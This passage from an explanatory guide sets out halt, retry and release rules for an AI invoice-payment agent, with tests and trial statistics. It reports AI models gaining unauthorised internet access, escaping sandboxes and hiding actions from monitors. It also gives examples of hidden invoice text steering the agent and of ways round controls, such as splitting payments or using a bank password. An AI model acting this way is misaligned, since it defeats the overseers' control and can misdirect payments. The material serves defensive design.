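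An earlier freeze at Anthropic shows the limits of such reviews. In April, the company stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. Every repaired environment had to pass a new certification before entering another training run. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. In response, Anthropic tightened the criteria for dismissing a flag.

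#### Who decides that the condition is met?

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. The promise does not specify a test for resuming or who would make the decision.

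The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found weaknesses that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training and internal use on 1 October.

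OpenAI published its own account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, three weeks after the restart. Outside checks were still incomplete. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a separate pilot review. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

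In December 2026, Anthropic still had a hold in force on *pretraining*, the initial stage of training, for its next model. It had delayed this stage from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, chief executive Dario Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his essay, in which he gives the main aims as better security for the model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) and better alignment.

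Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough. This is a fair criticism of the release condition, which outsiders cannot check, but a weaker reason to doubt the delay itself. The same article notes that Anthropic's October stock-market filing had already disclosed a delay, and a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

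An invoice agent is much simpler than a frontier training run, so its owner can specify in advance a checkable release condition for each fault and the person who decides.

### The halt table

The company assigns roles to an accounts clerk, a systems engineer and the finance manager. The retry limits are starting values, which the owner should adjust with experience.

| Fault | Class | Checks before the agent continues | Retry limit | Who releases a latched halt |
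|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service timeout: the order database does not answer a query within 30 seconds | Self-clearing | The database answers a test query, and the controller reads the invoice and order again | 5 in ten minutes, or 20 in a day | Systems engineer |
| Rate limit: a service refuses requests because it has had too many | Self-clearing | The service's waiting time is over, and the number of requests fits the number of invoices | 3 in an hour | Systems engineer |
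| Connection lost in mid-payment | Self-clearing if the bank confirms the outcome, otherwise latched | The bank reports the payment as completed or finally rejected | 3 enquiries in 30 minutes, and no second payment in the meantime | Accounts clerk, after contacting the bank |
| Ledger checksum mismatch | Latched | The engineer has restored a good copy and brought it up to date from the bank's records | None | Finance manager |
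| Action outside the agent's authority | Latched | A reviewer has found what prompted the action and checked the rest of the session | None | Finance manager |
| Missing activity log | Latched | Logging works again, and other records account for the gap | None | Finance manager |
| Unclassified error | Latched | A reviewer has worked through the sorting questions | None | Systems engineer, with the finance manager if money may have moved |

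#### Timeouts and rate limits

A timeout may clear itself here because the query only reads an order, and repeating it changes nothing. If the bank doesn't respond to a payment request, the controller has to treat this as a connection lost in mid-payment. The daily limit catches a database that fails for a minute every hour but would never reach five timeouts in ten minutes.

When a service refuses requests because of a rate limit, the service is working and the cause is known. Waiting is usually enough, but the controller should check why the agent sent so many requests. If the agent handles 300 invoices a day and each needs four requests, it should send 1,200 requests a day. If the controller counts 1,200 in an hour, the agent is probably repeating itself, and waiting would slow the loop without stopping it. The halt should then latch at once, even if the agent has retries left.

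#### A payment without a reply

Suppose the connection drops at 14:02. At 14:03 the controller queries the bank about the payment and receives "not found". The bank is working through a backlog and pays the supplier at 14:05. If the controller had treated "not found" as "not paid" and sent a new payment at 14:04, the supplier would have received the money twice. Only a definite answer should end this halt. These limits assume that the bank does not support idempotency keys. If it did, the controller could resend the original request while the bank still had the key on record.

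This halt needs to cover only one invoice. The agent can continue with the others once the connection returns, much as the steer-by-wire car keeps driving with one motor latched. A bad ledger, an unauthorised action or a missing log should stop the whole agent, because each is a reason to doubt everything else the agent does.

#### The ledger

A *checksum* is a number calculated from a set of data, and it will almost certainly change if the data change. A mismatch may mean that someone altered the ledger outside the normal route, or that the system stopped halfway through saving an entry. The agent must not be able to recalculate and save the checksum, because it could then remove the mismatch and leave the wrong entry in place.

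PostgreSQL can rebuild itself automatically because its log holds every change since the last completed checkpoint, but a nightly copy of the ledger lacks the payments made after it was saved. If the controller restored last night's copy at three in the afternoon, perhaps 180 invoices that the agent had paid that day would look unpaid, and the agent would pay them again. The engineer has to add these payments from the bank's records before the agent resumes.

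#### Authority

An invoice might contain hidden text that tells the agent to change a supplier's bank details. If the agent tries, the controller blocks the change. The halt should still latch, because whatever misled the agent may also have affected actions within its authority, such as approving a false invoice for £4,900. The agent could also get round a limit, for example by splitting an £8,000 invoice into two permitted payments of £4,000, so the controller has to add up all payments for each invoice.

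*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes a design in which every act by an agent passes through the authorisation path and is logged. This is a target, and the book reports no measurements. Its guarantee that every act carries a verified authorisation depends on a correct control point on every route an agent can use to act. If somebody also gives the invoice agent a password for the bank's website, the agent can bypass the controller and all its limits.

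The person who set the task should not release this halt alone. By contrast, when the monitor for Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, a coding tool, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before it continues. If another program is using the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. A user can judge whether the action was wanted, but a clerk who is waiting for the agent to finish has a reason to approve it and may not know what else the agent did.

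#### The log and unlisted errors

The controller should write each log entry before acting, and should not act if the write fails. A full disk then halts the agent before it does anything unrecorded. A gap in an existing log is more serious, because the agent may have been working at the time and the log cannot show what caused the gap. If entries are missing from 11:10 to 11:25, the reviewer has to use bank, ledger and mail server records to list every payment, ledger change and email from those 15 minutes.

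Unlisted errors should become rarer as reviewers classify them. Suppose the agent encounters 12 in its first month, and reviewers find that nine are timeouts under different names, all on queries that only read data. If the owner adds those nine codes to the timeout rule, only the other three will still latch and need a reviewer.

### Testing the table

The owner should test the rules on a copy of the system with a dummy bank, and write down the expected result of each test beforehand. To inject the seven faults, a tester can:

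- delay the database's answer beyond 30 seconds;
- make the dummy bank refuse requests as too frequent;
- cut the connection before the bank receives a payment request, after it has paid but before it replies, and after the reply has arrived but before the controller has saved it;
- change one figure in the ledger without updating the checksum;
- tell the agent to pay an invoice for £6,000;
- make the log impossible to write to and, in a separate test, delete 15 minutes of it;
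- return an error code that is not on the list.

The controller's saved record may look the same after each of the three broken connections, with an entry for the attempt but none for the result. But the supplier has the money in only two of the cases, so a controller that handles one correctly may get another wrong.

#### Two faults at once

Seven faults make 21 possible pairs, few enough to test them all. One fault can disable the check for another. For example, a rate limit may cause the bank to refuse an enquiry about a lost payment. If the controller treats every answer except "completed" as "not paid", it will pay twice.

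When two faults of different classes occur together, the stricter class should apply. If the database times out during a ledger mismatch, its next response ends the timeout but must not release the halt for the mismatch.

#### Restarting the agent during a latched halt

The tester should latch a halt and then close and reopen the agent's program, reboot the server, open a new session and start a second copy of the agent on another machine. The halt has to stay in effect in all four cases. A latch held only in the program's memory disappears at the first restart, and one stored in a file on a single server does not stop the second copy.

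Two further tests are worth adding. In the first, the tester makes the latch record unreadable, and the controller should treat the halt as still latched. In the second, the tester types "The fault is fixed, please continue" into the agent's chat window, and the halt should stay latched, because only the controller can accept a release, and only from the named person.

The model's reaction to a refusal also needs testing. OpenAI tested Astra on office tasks that began just after an automatic reviewer had rejected an action. Astra passed if it stopped or looked for a safer alternative, and failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a poor configuration to bypass the reviewer. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to circumvent the reviewer. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the owner of the invoice agent can run the same kind of test with refused payments.

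#### Adding tests from real failures

Tests cover only what their designers thought of. In its later assessment of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic concedes that its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests, including a misconfigured security exercise with no permitted solution. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access and built new evaluations from those failures.

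It also changed what it monitors. IT Brief UK reports that the new system follows the direction of a whole session, not only single actions, and can pause the session if the model seems to be bypassing an instruction or safety boundary. The invoice controller could do the same to catch an agent that makes 40 small corrections to one supplier's account, each within its authority. Whenever a real halt surprises the reviewers, they should add it to the tests.

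#### Repeat halts and reviewer delay

Once the agent is handling real invoices, the owner should count how many halts recur from the same cause within a week of release. If six of the 40 latched halts in a month recur this way, the repeat rate is 15%, and reviewers should find out why their review did not remove the cause.

The owner should also measure how long each latched halt waits for a decision. A typical wait of 25 minutes can hide a few 14-hour waits that begin after the office closes. Having someone on call, or not letting the agent make payments at night, may fix this. The owner needs to track both the wait time and the repeat rate, because reviewers can improve one at the expense of the other. If the typical wait falls from 25 minutes to four while the repeat rate climbs from 15% to 35%, the reviewers are probably approving halts without examining them.

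#### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the tester runs 300 independent trials in which a self-clearing halt could end wrongly, and sees no wrong restart. The true rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, each trial would have a 99% chance of going well, and the chance of 300 good results in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. A higher rate would make such a run even less likely. The trials therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the rate of wrong restarts, in line with the rule of thumb of 3 divided by the number of trials.

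An upper bound of 1% may be too high. An agent with 20 self-clearing halts a day would have 7,300 a year, and a rate just under 1% would mean about 70 wrong restarts. One wrong restart in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the owner would have to fix the cause and start counting again.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If the tester repeats ten scenarios 30 times each, and the controller always responds to a scenario in the same way, the 300 trials provide no more information than ten, and the upper bound is about 26%. The tester should vary the invoices, the timing and the point at which each fault occurs, in roughly the proportions the agent will meet in real use. A new version of the language model may propose different actions after a halt, so the owner should repeat the trials before the new version handles payments.
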